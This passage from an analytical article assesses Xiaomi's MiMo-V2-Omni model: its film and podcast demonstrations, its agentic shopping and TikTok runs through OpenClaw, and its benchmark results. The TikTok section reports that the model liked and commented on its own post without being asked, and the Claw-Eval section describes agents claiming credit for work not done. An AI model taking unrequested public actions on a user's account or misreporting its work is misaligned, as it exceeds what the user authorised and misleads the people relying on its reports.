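The model's answer, in Chinese, identified this structure and gave timed examples. At 00:58 the girl hears a panda eating bamboo, while the picture shows a woman snapping celery. At 01:43 a bag breaks on the stairs, fruit rolls down, and the girl calls it a mudslide. At 01:51 tap water running over broccoli and tomatoes becomes a dolphin jumping into the sea. The answer concluded that the scene turns a mother's hard, repetitive work into something poetic.

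To produce this, the model had to connect words with pictures at the right moments and see that the same pattern kept returning. Xiaomi claimed more, namely that the model grasped what the sounds meant. The clip doesn't establish that, because the girl says aloud what each sound suggests to her. A model could transcribe her words, look at the pictures and write much the same answer without making anything of the crunch of the celery. The answer also gives several of her phrases in English, including "A panda eating bamboo", which may mean that the clip had English subtitles. (The model used English for some of its own terms too, so this is only a hint.)

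Xiaomi could have tested whether the model used the audio by running the clip again with the noises removed but the speech left in, and then without subtitles. Swapping two of the noises would have been a harder test. If the celery were paired with the sound of running water, a model that used the audio should detect the mismatch.

The answer also seems to confuse two of the characters. The film is almost certainly Shao Yihui's *Her Story* (2024), whose Chinese title means "good things". In that film, the woman in the studio is a neighbour, and the woman doing the housework is the girl's mother. The model described a mother "or female caregiver" playing a game with her daughter in the studio, and when the film cut to the woman in the kitchen, it treated her as the same person. This undermines part of its interpretation, in which the mother plays the sounds of her own chores to her daughter,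 but the pairs of sounds and images are convincing.

### The seven-hour podcast

The third case was an uncut seven-hour interview with Xie Saining, an AI researcher who had co-founded a company with Yann LeCun. Xiaomi said the model took in the whole recording in one pass, without first splitting it or summarising any of it. This is plausible, because seven hours of audio comes to about 157,500 tokens at the documented rate, or 60 per cent of the context window.

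The model returned a summary of about 500 words under six headings, covering the new company, Xie's research and career, his view of leadership and his opinion of the AI industry. According to the summary, Xie argues that language models are "word models", which lose information about the physical world when they turn video and sound into discrete tokens. He favours LeCun's approach, in which a model learns by predicting representations of the world. V-JEPA 2, the basis of Nexar's collision system, uses this approach, so the BADAS results are some evidence for his view.

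Several specific details suggest that the model drew on the interview and not just on general knowledge of Xie. In the summary, he compares himself to the football coach Jürgen Klopp, who called himself "the normal one", and sees himself as a battery for his team. Xiaomi also said that the summary captured the logical threads connecting arguments across hours. That is harder to see, because the summary sorts the points by topic and gives no times, so a reader can't tell whether the details came from all seven hours or mostly from the first two.

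The summary begins with "Based on the interview transcript", which is odd for a model that was supposed to be listening to a recording. The phrase may be a habit from training, where summaries of interviews usually start from text. Or the model may have received a transcript, in which case the demonstration would test long reading and provide little evidence about hearing. Xiaomi's description of the test makes this less likely, but the summary doesn't rule it out, because every point in it could have come from written words. A question about a laugh, a change of tone or a noise in the room would have been a better test of hearing.

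According to the summary, Xie contributed to MoCo, MAE and DINO, three well-known projects at Meta's research laboratory. All three are methods for training a model on images without human labels. Xie is an author of the original MoCo and MAE papers, but he is not an author of *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO.

The mistake is easy to make, because DINO came partly from the same laboratory in the same period and Xie may well have discussed it in the interview. If so, the summary credited him with a project he had only talked about. Someone who read the summary instead of listening to the seven-hour interview would have no reason to suspect the error, because the wrong name is listed with two correct ones.

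## How did the model shop and publish a video in a browser?

In Xiaomi's other two demonstrations, the model worked on live websites. In one, it ordered a phone from a Chinese online shop, and in the other, it made a short video and published it on TikTok. Both used OpenClaw, a program that runs on the user's computer and works with models from many companies. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released it under another name in November 2025.

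In Xiaomi's runs, OpenClaw controlled the browser, the files and the terminal, where a computer accepts typed commands, while MiMo-V2-Omni chose the actions.

### One step of the loop

OpenClaw can show a web page to a model as a screenshot or as a snapshot, which is a text list of the page's headings, buttons and fields. According to OpenClaw's *Browser control API*, the items in a snapshot carry reference numbers that the model can use to act on them. Here is an invented shop page, in the format of Playwright's *Snapshots*, a guide to the browser-control software that OpenClaw relies on:

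```
- heading "Phone, black, 256 GB" [ref=e12]
- text: 4,999 yuan
- button "Contact seller" [ref=e31]
- button "Add to basket" [ref=e34]
- button "Buy now" [ref=e35]
```

Suppose the model is about to ask for a discount. It has to match that aim to the button "Contact seller" and write a tool call such as this:

```
{"name": "browser", "arguments": {"action": "click", "ref": "e31"}}
```

OpenClaw finds the button, clicks it and returns the new state of the page, which now contains a chat box. The model then types its first message. If the click fails, OpenClaw returns an error message, and the model can request a new snapshot and try again. It may need new reference numbers anyway, because they can change when the browser loads another page.

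Choosing e31 is an easy case of GUI grounding because the button's label is in the text. Other pages are harder because, for example, a button may be a small picture with no label. OpenClaw can then add the reference numbers to a screenshot, or let the model click at coordinates that it has to find by sight.

Models often choose the right action but perform it in the wrong place. Henry, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *OmniGUI*, tested models on recorded smartphone tasks, giving them a screenshot, a video clip and sound at every step. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the right kind of action in 80.0 per cent of steps, but got the whole action right, including the position or the text, in only 63.6 per cent. In one task it correctly chose to tap the subtitle icon, but gave coordinates far from it.

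Xiaomi wrote that MiMo-V2-Omni saw what was on the screen, but also that on TikTok the model analysed the page's DOM, the browser's internal tree of everything on the page. Some of the work was therefore reading text, so it is unclear how much the model depended on its vision.

According to Xiaomi's API documentation, which covers several of its models, tool results could contain only text, so a framework had to send any screenshot separately in a user message. Developers also could not force the model to use a particular tool, because the service ignored that setting. Xiaomi recommended sending the model's earlier reasoning back with every request, which preserved the reasons for past actions but used more of the context window.

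The documentation also warned that the model "does not always generate valid JSON", the format of the tool call above, and might invent arguments that the function does not have. In the example, the model might leave out a bracket or add a "discount" argument to a click. The documentation told developers to check the arguments before running anything.

Xiaomi did not publish how often MiMo-V2-Omni makes such mistakes. It reported that an update in February 2026 raised the tool-calling accuracy of the older MiMo-V2-Flash from 64 to 97.0 per cent when the model reasoned before answering. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of 14 models, the software rejected 3.3 per cent of all tool calls because they did not match the required format.

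Checking the format catches only some mistakes. If the model had chosen e35, the "Buy now" button, instead of e31, the call would still have been valid and OpenClaw would have clicked it.

### The phone order

The user in the shopping case was a student who enjoyed travel photography and wanted help choosing among the three Xiaomi 17 phones. The model had to look for advice on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network full of product tips, recommend a phone, then order it on the shopping site JD.com and try to get a better price.

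The model went through more than a dozen posts and formed a recommendation. On JD.com it compared prices at several sellers, then bargained with customer service over chat. According to Xiaomi's release note, the representative was human. The model then put the phone in the basket and placed the order. Along the way it kept track of several browser tabs, handled unusually built pages and resumed work after a site's anti-bot defences interrupted it.

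The bargaining is the most impressive part, because nobody can script a conversation with an unpredictable person. But Xiaomi's written account omits which phone the model recommended, the price, and whether the representative agreed to a discount. Xiaomi says that the model completed the checkout but doesn't mention payment. The Decoder's *Xiaomi launches three MiMo AI models to power agents, robots, and voice* described a completed purchase, but it retold Xiaomi's account and included no independent test.

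It is also unclear what would have counted as failure. An order for any of the three phones could pass as a success, and so could an unsuccessful attempt to bargain. A stricter test can change the result. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) had agents choose a restaurant for a dinner party from conflicting records. They picked the right one in 522 of 531 attempts but met all nine requirements in only 152, mostly because they failed to name the files that supported their choice. A similar checklist for the phone might cover the recommendation, seller, storage size, final price and delivery address.

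Xiaomi reported "no human intervention at any step", but someone had probably signed in to JD.com and saved a delivery address before the run began. OpenClaw's *Browser login* advises people to sign in to websites by hand and not to give the model their passwords, because automated logins often trigger defences and can lock the account. Xiaomi's claim is compatible with this preparation if it covers only the steps after the model received its instruction.

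### The TikTok video and the office work

In the second browser case, Xiaomi asked MiMo-V2-Omni to make a 15-second video introducing itself, with tech-style sound effects, and upload it to TikTok. The model could produce only text, so it made the video by writing code.

The model designed four scenes: particles gathering around a glowing title, animated cards showing the model's abilities, a series of features, and a final burst of particles with a slogan. The code also generated all the sound, including a low bass, electronic tones, digital glitches and whooshes between scenes. During rendering, a Chinese font caused an error, but the model found the cause, fixed it and continued. The finished 1080p video took about 30 seconds to produce, which is probably the rendering time alone.

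The model then opened TikTok's upload page, submitted the file and monitored the upload until it reached 100 per cent. The caption field was not a standard text box, and the usual ways of entering text failed. The model examined the page's structure, found a method that worked and entered the caption. It clicked "publish", waited for the video to enter review, liked its own post and left a comment introducing itself. A few minutes later it checked the page again and found that the video was public.

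The instruction Xiaomi quotes did not ask for a like or a comment. The model may have added them itself, or the framework's settings may have included further instructions. Either way, a user who asks for an upload may not expect other public actions from the same account, and those actions may also break the platform's rules.

Xiaomi's account doesn't mention the model watching the finished video, though an omni-modal model could have checked whether each whoosh came at the right moment. Neither browser task, as Xiaomi describes them, required hearing.

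Extra input can even make a model less accurate. Henry and colleagues found that, on screens where a still picture contained everything necessary, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell by about nine points when it also received video and sound. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy hardly changed.

Xiaomi also described office work in which the model produced Word, Excel, PDF and PowerPoint files, which the company called "near-final versions". In one example, the model helped plan university applications for China's 2026 entrance examination. It searched the web, processed files using "skills" (written instructions for particular jobs), and made a spreadsheet that sorted its recommendations into tiers. The examination takes place in June, so a spreadsheet made for the March launch had to rely on admission results from earlier years. Xiaomi did not report any check of the figures, although a wrong cut-off score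 could cause a student to miss out on a place.

### How often would it have worked?

Xiaomi counted ten steps in the TikTok case. These must be stages of the work, because each needed several actions. Entering the caption, for example, took at least one failed attempt, a look at the page's structure and another attempt. The phone order was probably longer. Opening 13 posts and returning to the list each time already takes 26 actions, so 60 actions is a reasonable guess for the whole order.

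Xiaomi does not appear to have published logs of the runs, the number of attempts or a failure rate. The failure rate matters because small errors compound over a long task. If each action succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, a task of *n* actions succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that gets 99 per cent of its actions right would complete a 60-action task about 55 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent that falls to about 5 per cent. To complete 90 per cent of such tasks, it would have to get more than 99.8 per cent of its actions right.

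One recorded success isn't enough to tell these agents apart. An agent that completes a task only 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. Nothing suggests that Xiaomi needed that many, but a recording of the successful run would look much the same if it had.

The assumption that errors are never repaired is too harsh, however, since MiMo-V2-Omni did repair some. If an agent notices and corrects a share *r* of its errors, its effective success rate per action rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. Over 60 actions, this makes a large difference:

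| Share of errors repaired | Task success at 95% per action | Task success at 99% per action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 55% |
| 50% | 22% | 74% |
| 80% | 55% | 89% |
| 90% | 74% | 94% |

An agent that gets 95 per cent of its actions right and repairs four in five of its errors is as reliable as one that gets 99 per cent right and repairs none. The repairs take extra time and tokens, but for long tasks they may be the easier way to make an agent reliable.

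MiMo-V2-Omni recovered from the font error, the problem with the caption field and the interruptions by anti-automation checks, but these examples don't show how often it recovers. These errors were also easier to notice because something visibly stopped working. If the model had put the wrong storage size in the basket, the website would have accepted it, and the model would have had to compare the basket with the request to notice the mistake. Some errors are also hard to undo even after the model notices them. It can delete a wrong caption before publishing the video, but afterwards people may already have seen it.

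Errors are not independent either. In the OmniGUI test, Gemini 3 Pro got every step right in 33.4 per cent of the tasks. (The figures used here come from the paper's results table, and its text gives slightly different ones.) With an average of 3.64 steps per task and a success rate of 63.6 per cent per step, the simple formula predicts only about 19 per cent. Part of the difference is due to some tasks being very short. Errors probably also clustered in the difficult tasks.

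When errors cluster, the overall success rate is higher, but difficult tasks are more likely to fail, since an agent that can't operate a certain kind of menu may fail on it every time. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the test could not measure recovery from mistakes, because at each step the model received the correct history of earlier actions, even if it had chosen different ones.

Repeated runs would have answered the question directly. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu et al., 2026) gave agents four attempts at each task on a Mac and reported how often they succeeded on a single attempt, on at least one of the four, and on all four. Agents that were similar in how often they succeeded at least once could differ a lot in how often they succeeded all four times. The all-four rate matters most to someone who wants to leave an agent alone with a shopping account.

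### Was it a clean test of the model?

Xiaomi wrote that the division of labour with OpenClaw made the results "a clean test of the model's own agentic intelligence", as opposed to hard-coded automation. The contrast with automation is fair, but besides carrying out the model's clicks, a framework determines how much of a page the model receives, which tools are available, how informative the error messages are, and whether the model gets ready-made instructions.

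These choices can greatly affect how many tasks a model completes. Fu and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 676 Mac tasks. With only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, the model completed 39.2 per cent on a single attempt. It completed 66.9 per cent with AgentS3, a framework that divides the work among several agents, and 73.7 per cent with OpenClaw.

Most of OpenClaw's advantage came from its library of skills. On tasks that no skill covered, most models did worse with OpenClaw than with the plain screenshots. InternVL models could hardly use OpenClaw because they failed to produce tool calls in the required format.

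*ClawsBench* (2026) also suggests that skills and instructions affect how well models perform in OpenClaw. Without them, four models' task completion rates were 2 to 29 percentage points higher in their own developers' frameworks than in OpenClaw. With them, the gap was 1 to 6 points. A model's success in an OpenClaw demonstration may therefore depend heavily on the skills and instructions it was given. Xiaomi mentions skills in the university example but doesn't list any for the two browser cases.

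The framework's effect also depends on the model. In *ClawArena* (2026), where the information changes while agents work, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 68.28 with OpenClaw and 44.50 with Anthropic's Claude Code, but the Chinese model Kimi-K2.5 did best with Claude Code. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which covers programming, a framework called nanobot scored 10.3 points behind the best framework with one model and 2.1 points behind with another.

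There is also good evidence on Xiaomi's side. Koc and colleagues tested 12 models in five frameworks on 100 everyday tasks, in 53,100 runs. The models' average success rates ranged from 18.8 to 62.5 per cent, while the frameworks' averages ranged only from 42.9 to 45.2. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, the top framework, but it led by only a hundredth of a point, so the result does little to favour it. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models ranked in the same order in three framework settings on long research tasks. The choice of framework had little effect on a model's best result in three attempts and more on its average, so it mainly affected how consistently the model did well.

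The choice of model generally seems to matter more than the choice among good frameworks, but a single result can still depend heavily on the framework. In ShellBench, Meta's Muse Wonder Full completed 56.0 per cent of its attempts in one framework and 38.1 per cent in another, a difference hidden by the averages. The tasks also used typed commands and programming interfaces rather than websites on a screen, and the models were newer than MiMo-V2-Omni. The studies from April and June, which found larger differences, are closer to the conditions of Xiaomi's launch.

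Xiaomi could have separated the model's contribution from OpenClaw's by repeating the phone order with the skills removed, in a second framework, and with only screenshots and a mouse. It could also have run a competitor's model in the same OpenClaw setup. *Claw-Eval* avoids commercial and popular frameworks and uses its own small one that treats every model alike, because such products change between releases and nobody can reproduce an old score after an update. Xiaomi gave no version number for OpenClaw, so outsiders could not have recreated the setup exactly even while MiMo-V2-Omni was in service.

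## How did it score against other models, and who did the measuring?

Most of MiMo-V2-Omni's published scores come from Xiaomi, which chose both the tests and the models it was compared with. In these results, MiMo-V2-Omni is close to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and it scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the five tests with figures for both. Outsiders tested it almost entirely on text, so there is hardly any independent evidence of how well it handles audio.

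### Xiaomi's own scores

Xiaomi's product page names six tests of perception and six of agent work, but shows the results only in charts. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison*, a page on a site that collects benchmark scores, lists figures for all six agent tests. The Decoder read some other scores off the charts, and Xiaomi printed the PinchBench and Claw-Eval scores of several models on its page for MiMo-V2-Pro. These sources mostly repeat Xiaomi's numbers, without new tests of the model. An exception is the OmniGAIA score for Gemini 3 Pro, which the test's makers, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026), reported in *OmniGAIA*.

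In this table, "chart only" means the figure seems to appear only in Xiaomi's charts, and a dash means no figure for that rival turned up.

| Test | What it covers | MiMo-V2-Omni | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU-Pro | Speech, sounds and music | chart only | – | – | – |
| BigBench-Audio | Reasoning questions asked aloud | chart only | – | – | – |
| MMMU-Pro | University-level questions with pictures | 76.8 | 73.9 | – | – |
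| CharXiv RQ | Reasoning about scientific charts | chart only | – | – | – |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | chart only | – | – | – |
| FutureOmni | Predicting what happens next | chart only | – | – | – |
| MM-BrowserComp | Web research involving images | 52.0 | – | lower | lower |
| OmniGAIA | Research starting from video and sound | 49.8 | – | – | 62.5 |
| Claw-Eval | Office, media and advice tasks | 54.8 | 66.3 | 59.6 or 50.0 | 51.9 |
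| PinchBench | Everyday OpenClaw tasks | 81.2 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 67.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repairs | 74.8 | 80.8 | – | – |
| GDPVal | Professional work | 47.0 | 53.5 | – | – |

Xiaomi claimed that the model beat Gemini 3 Pro overall on audio. On images, it said the model beat Claude Opus 4.6, which the MMMU-Pro figures support, and was approaching Gemini 3. Xiaomi didn't claim to beat any named rival on video, and The Decoder reported that the model fell short of Gemini 3 Pro there.

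MiMo-V2-Omni scored 74.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, which means it solved 374 of the 500 repairs. That is 30 fewer than Opus 4.6 and only seven more than MiMo-V2-Flash solved in December. In April, Codesota, another site that collects scores, ranked MiMo-V2-Omni 21st of 81 models on this test.

The GDPVal figures are harder to interpret. LLM Stats gives them for GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which compares models' work in pairs and computes Elo ratings, as in chess. According to *MiMo-V2-Omni-0327*, its page on an updated version of the model, the firm converts these ratings into scores by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. If LLM Stats used the converted scores, MiMo-V2-Omni was rated 1,440 and Opus 4.6 was rated 1,570. With that 130-point gap, MiMo-V2-Omni's work would win about one comparison in three.

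### "Outperforming" or "on par"?

In describing the agent results, Xiaomi wrote on its product page that the model was "outperforming Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2 across multiple core metrics", and in its release note that it was "on par with Gemini 3 Pro" on omni-modal agent tasks.

MiMo-V2-Omni beat Gemini 3 Pro on MM-BrowserComp and, by 2.9 points, on Claw-Eval. It trailed by 12.7 points on OmniGAIA, if the test makers' figure is the right one to use. Two wins and a clear loss can reasonably be called "on par", and the product page mentions only the wins.

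The claim about GPT-5.2 is less certain, because the sources disagree on its Claw-Eval score. The Decoder gives 59.6, which would put GPT-5.2 ahead of MiMo-V2-Omni, while Xiaomi's page for MiMo-V2-Pro gives 50.0, which would put it behind. The Decoder may have misread the chart, since the same article attributes MiMo-V2-Pro's PinchBench score of 81 to Claw-Eval. But Xiaomi could also have used results from two settings of GPT-5.2. Scores can depend heavily on how long a model may reason before answering. In *Claw-Eval*, raising this limit from low to high added 23.6 points to one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores and at most 3.7 to GPT-5.4's.

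Xiaomi wrote on the product page that the model performed "on par with the industry's most powerful reasoning models" in office work and programming. That is consistent with its PinchBench result, but Opus 4.6 was at least six points ahead on both SWE-Bench Verified and GDPVal, so the release note's "highly competitive" is the better description.

### OmniGAIA: research that starts from a video

OmniGAIA is probably the closest of the twelve tests to what Xiaomi built the model for. Each of its 360 tasks starts from a video with sound, or from a picture and an audio recording, and also requires outside information. The model can search the web, open pages and run code.

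In an invented example, a travel film shows a bridge with its name on a plate, and the guide mentions that her grandfather was born the year it opened. The model is asked how old he was when the city first hosted the Olympic Games. It has to read the plate, hear the remark, look up two dates and subtract, then write the answer itself, since there are no options to choose from.

Li and colleagues built the tasks largely with other AI models. Gemini 3 Flash described the scenes, speech and background sounds in the source material. DeepSeek-V3.2 linked the people, places and events into a graph and searched for more facts to add to it. The researchers then replaced some of the names with vague descriptions so that a model could not skip to the last step. Two models removed questions that could be answered with only one kind of input or without tools. Finally, three graduate students checked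 each question against the original media.

Gemini 3 Pro answered 62.5 per cent correctly, Gemini 3 Flash 51.7 and Alibaba's open model Qwen3-Omni 13.3. MiMo-V2-Omni's 49.8 is about level with the smaller Gemini model and far above the open models of the time. With 360 tasks, scores near 50 have a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the 1.9-point difference from Gemini 3 Flash could easily be chance. The gap to Gemini 3 Pro is too large to be chance, provided that Xiaomi used the same tools and grading for both models.

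Xiaomi probably averaged three or more runs, so its procedure may have differed in at least this way. A single run cannot score 49.8 per cent, because 179 correct answers give 49.7 and 180 give 50.0.

The test may also favour Gemini, because a detail that Gemini 3 Flash missed, such as a faint sound or a small sign, was unlikely to end up in a question. The students could correct the model's mistakes, but they would never have received a question about something it had missed.

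Scores on this test also depend on how well a model uses tools. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on successful examples of tool use and on corrections of its errors, its score rose from 13.3 to 20.8.

LLM Stats ranks MiMo-V2-Omni first on its *OmniGAIA* and *MM-BrowserComp* lists, but both rankings are meaningless because neither list includes any other model. Two Gemini models had already scored higher on OmniGAIA.

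### FutureOmni: what happens next?

*FutureOmni* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests anticipation, which Xiaomi said it had trained the model for. It has 1,034 multiple-choice questions about 919 videos, which last 2 minutes 44 seconds on average.

They started with about 18,000 YouTube videos and discarded those in which little changed on screen. To find videos in which sound mattered, they had a model describe each one with and without its soundtrack, and kept the half whose descriptions differed most. Other models then located events and picked pairs in which one led to the other within 30 seconds. GPT-4o and human reviewers checked the resulting questions.

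The wrong answers come in four kinds, each meant to catch a particular weakness. In another invented example, a woman puts a pan of oil on the stove and walks to the window to take a phone call. A smoke alarm starts to beep. What happens next?

| Answer | Why a model might choose it |
|---|---|
| She hurries back and takes the pan off the heat | This is the correct answer |
| She goes on chatting by the window | It fits the picture but ignores the alarm |
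| Office workers file out of a building | It fits the alarm but not the kitchen |
| She puts the pan on the stove | It did happen, but earlier |
| The oil overheats | It caused the alarm, so it can't be what follows |

The score is the percentage of correct choices, so the test needs no judge. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 64.8 per cent. Qwen3-Omni scored 53.1 per cent, and GPT-4o, which received the pictures without the sound, scored 49.7. The models did worst on the shortest videos, where even Gemini 3 Flash scored only 40.8 per cent. The researchers think that short clips don't give a model enough of the story to predict from. Emergencies were also difficult. Gemini 3 Flash answered 58.7 per cent of those questions correctly, compared with 80.3 per cent of the questions about surveillance footage.

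This tests anticipation much better than Xiaomi's dashcam film does, because a prediction can be wrong. It is still easier than warning a driver, because the possible outcomes are written out, the researchers chose events that follow logically from earlier ones, and the model does not have to decide when to speak.

A good FutureOmni score would be the most direct evidence for what Xiaomi said about the model's training, but the score appears only in the chart. The Decoder said the model trailed Gemini 3 Pro on video but didn't specify whether this was on FutureOmni, VideoMME or both.

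### PinchBench: 23 jobs for OpenClaw

MiMo-V2-Omni came closest to Opus 4.6 on PinchBench, a set of everyday jobs for an OpenClaw agent, including scheduling meetings, sorting email, writing code and managing files. Kilo Code made the test to help its customers choose a model for their agents, according to its *Claw-some AI Agent Testing*.

One of the 23 tasks is just to reply to a greeting. In another, the agent has to turn a request in ordinary language into a valid calendar file. For example, given "lunch with Mei next Thursday at one", it would have to work out the date and write the appointment in a format that calendar programs accept.

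With so few tasks, each is worth about 4.3 points. The 0.3-point gap between Opus 4.6 and MiMo-V2-Omni is therefore less than a tenth of a task. The four best models on Xiaomi's list, including two of its own, scored within about half a task of one another. Gemini 3 Pro trailed by about three tasks.

The first version of the test also had faults. Kilo Code acknowledged in *PinchBench 2.0 is here* that at least one task had been practically impossible. The grading software sometimes started before the record of the agent's work was complete, which produced wrong scores without any error message. The new version has 148 tasks, chosen after a comparison with what OpenClaw users do.

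BestHub's *Xiaomi’s MiMo‑V2‑Omni*, a repost of a Xiaomi article, credited the model with the highest average on PinchBench, but Xiaomi's page for MiMo-V2-Pro lists Opus 4.6 first. The public leaderboard may have changed between the two, and the margins are so small that a slight change in scores could alter the order. Kilo Code was not a disinterested tester, because it was one of five partners that offered free access to MiMo-V2-Pro at launch. Nothing suggests that this affected the scores.

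### Claw-Eval: a stricter test, with familiar names

Claw-Eval is broader. The version published in April 2026 has 300 tasks: 161 in office software and online services, 101 involving videos, images, documents or visual programming, and 38 in which the agent advises a simulated client who reveals what they want only when asked.

The software records the agent's actions, collects logs from the services it used and saves the final state of the files. This prevents an agent from earning credit by claiming it did something it didn't do. The grading breaks the tasks into 2,159 requirements, about seven per task. A program checks objective requirements, such as the contents of a file, and an AI model judges matters such as the quality of a text.

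The score for one attempt is:

score = S × (αC + βR)

C is the share of the task completed, with some requirements counting more than others. R is the share of tools that the agent got working again after a deliberately introduced fault. The weights α and β add up to 1. S is normally 1, but falls to 0 if the agent does something the task forbids. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, an agent that completes 90 per cent of a task and recovers from every fault scores 0.92. If it also sends an email it was told not to send, it scores 0.

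The researchers introduced no faults in the main comparison, which included MiMo-V2-Omni, so R was 1 for every model. With the weights in this example, an agent that did no harm but completed none of the task would still score 0.2. An attempt passes if it scores above 0.75, which here would require completing about 69 per cent of the task.

Each model tried every task three times. Opus 4.6 passed 70.4 per cent of the office and advice tasks on all three attempts, more than any other model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, 81.4. When the researchers introduced faults, the share of tasks that models passed at least once hardly changed, but the share they passed every time fell by up to 24 points.

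Xiaomi published its score of 54.8 in March, some weeks before this paper, and probably used an earlier version of the test, so the score can't safely be compared with the paper's.

It is also unclear how independent the test was. The Decoder's *Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.5-Pro takes aim at Claude Opus with hours-long autonomous coding* called Claw-Eval the company's own benchmark. The Claw-Eval paper names Peking University and the University of Hong Kong as the researchers' institutions. But four of its authors, including the first author and the project leader, have the same names as contributors to Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio, as listed in the references of *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). It is unlikely that all four matches are coincidences.

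Some of the test's makers may also have worked on Xiaomi's models, which is a reason to treat the results with caution but not to dismiss them. The researchers released the tasks and software so that others could repeat the tests, and Xiaomi's models did not score highest.

### What outsiders measured

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into a single Intelligence Index. The firm's original result for MiMo-V2-Omni seems to be available only in copies. Design for Online's *Xiaomi* (2026) gives an index score of 43.4 and credits it to Artificial Analysis. This score fits the scale the firm was using at the time. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026), dated the day after the launch in Beijing, gives scores of 49 for MiMo-V2-Pro, 45 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and 41 for MiMo-V2-Flash.

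Xiaomi updated the model on 27 March. LLMBase's *MiMo-V2-Omni-0327*, another copy of Artificial Analysis's data, gives the new version 44.9. The individual tests show where the gain came from:

| Test | Launch version | 27 March version |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 19.9 | 20.4 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 36.7 | 39.5 |
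| Terminal-Bench Hard (tasks on the command line) | 34.8 | 35.6 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 91.2 | 88.0 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 53.5 | 67.3 |
| LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 66.7 | 63.7 |
| Intelligence Index | 43.4 | 44.9 |

Instruction following improved by far the most, while performance on customer service and long texts got slightly worse. An agent has to follow instructions closely at every step, so users may have noticed the update more than its 1.5-point gain on the index suggests.

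All of these tests use text, so they help test Xiaomi's claim that there was "no tax" on the model for adding sight and hearing. MiMo-V2-Omni scored two points above MiMo-V2-Flash on the index and 1.4 points above it on SWE-Bench Verified. If the two models had similar backbones, adding sight and hearing did not leave Omni worse at text than Flash, although Omni also had three more months of development.

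LayerLens' *Xiaomi MiMo-V2 Evaluation* reported a separate set of text tests in March. The article also advertises the evaluation service that LayerLens sells. MiMo-V2-Omni solved 27 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, three more than MiMo-V2-Pro. On BIRD-CRITIC, which tests work with databases, MiMo-V2-Omni scored only 29.3 per cent, and the other two MiMo models scored no higher.

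The most surprising result was on Terminal-Bench, where the agent does system administration by typing commands. MiMo-V2-Omni scored 48.8 per cent, behind Opus 4.6 (58.8) but ahead of GPT-5.4 (45.0) and the larger MiMo-V2-Pro (42.5). LayerLens described the lead over MiMo-V2-Pro as 400 more correct answers out of 6,400 prompts, and concluded that multimodal training seemed to improve reasoning in general.

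That conclusion is too strong. The test probably had 80 tasks, because all the totals LayerLens gives for it are multiples of 80 and the percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 80. MiMo-V2-Omni would then have solved 39 tasks and MiMo-V2-Pro 34. A difference of five tasks could easily be due to chance, and the two models also differed in size and training.

LayerLens explained that GPT-5.4 scored only 16.7 per cent on AIME 2025 because it ran without extended reasoning. If GPT-5.4 also ran without it on Terminal-Bench, that partly accounts for MiMo-V2-Omni's lead there.

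No human-preference arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, seems to have ranked the model. *Claw-Eval* appears to be the only research paper that tested it. The paper's 52 video tasks are the only outside test of the model on video. Xiaomi claims that the model outperforms Gemini 3 Pro in audio, but the only support for this is a chart.

### Why 43 later became 24

By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis listed estimated index scores of 24 for MiMo-V2-Omni and 25 for the March update. MiMo-V2-Omni's score had dropped because Artificial Analysis changed the index, not because the model had become worse.

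The index's tests change between versions. Version 5.0.1, in use in late November, combines nine tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, HLE-Diamond and AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, according to Artificial Analysis's English page for the model. None of the seven tests in the table above remains in the same form. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* describes four weighted categories in version 5.0: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. A change in the tests or the weights moves every score, so 43 on the old index and 24 on the newer one measure different things. Models can be compared fairly only on the same version. On the newer scale, the median for models in MiMo-V2-Omni's price class was 12.

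The English page gives no score and says that the model has no public interface. Xiaomi had withdrawn it by then, so Artificial Analysis could not run the new tests.

Artificial Analysis also listed only text and images as inputs for the launch version, although the model accepted video and audio from the start. For the March update, the firm lists text, images, speech and video. The launch entry was probably incomplete. This did not affect the old index score, which came from text tests alone.

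By December 2026, newer models had scored much higher. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, from November, gives Anthropic's best public model 65 on the index. The same firm's *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, also from November, reports the score of Meta's low-cost model. MiMo-V2-Omni's 24 is an estimate and may belong to a slightly different version of the index, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Even so, both models were well ahead of it within nine months of its launch.

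## How do MiMo-V2-Pro and MiMo-V2-TTS fit together with it?

MiMo-V2-Pro planned tasks and wrote code, MiMo-V2-Omni processed pictures, video and sound, and MiMo-V2-TTS converted written answers to speech. Xiaomi presented all three as models for agents, but they were separate services. A developer building an assistant that could hear, plan and speak had to write the software that passed text between them.

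### What each model could do

| | MiMo-V2-Pro | MiMo-V2-Omni | MiMo-V2-TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Text | Text, images, video, audio | Text |
| Output | Text, tool calls | Text, tool calls | Speech |
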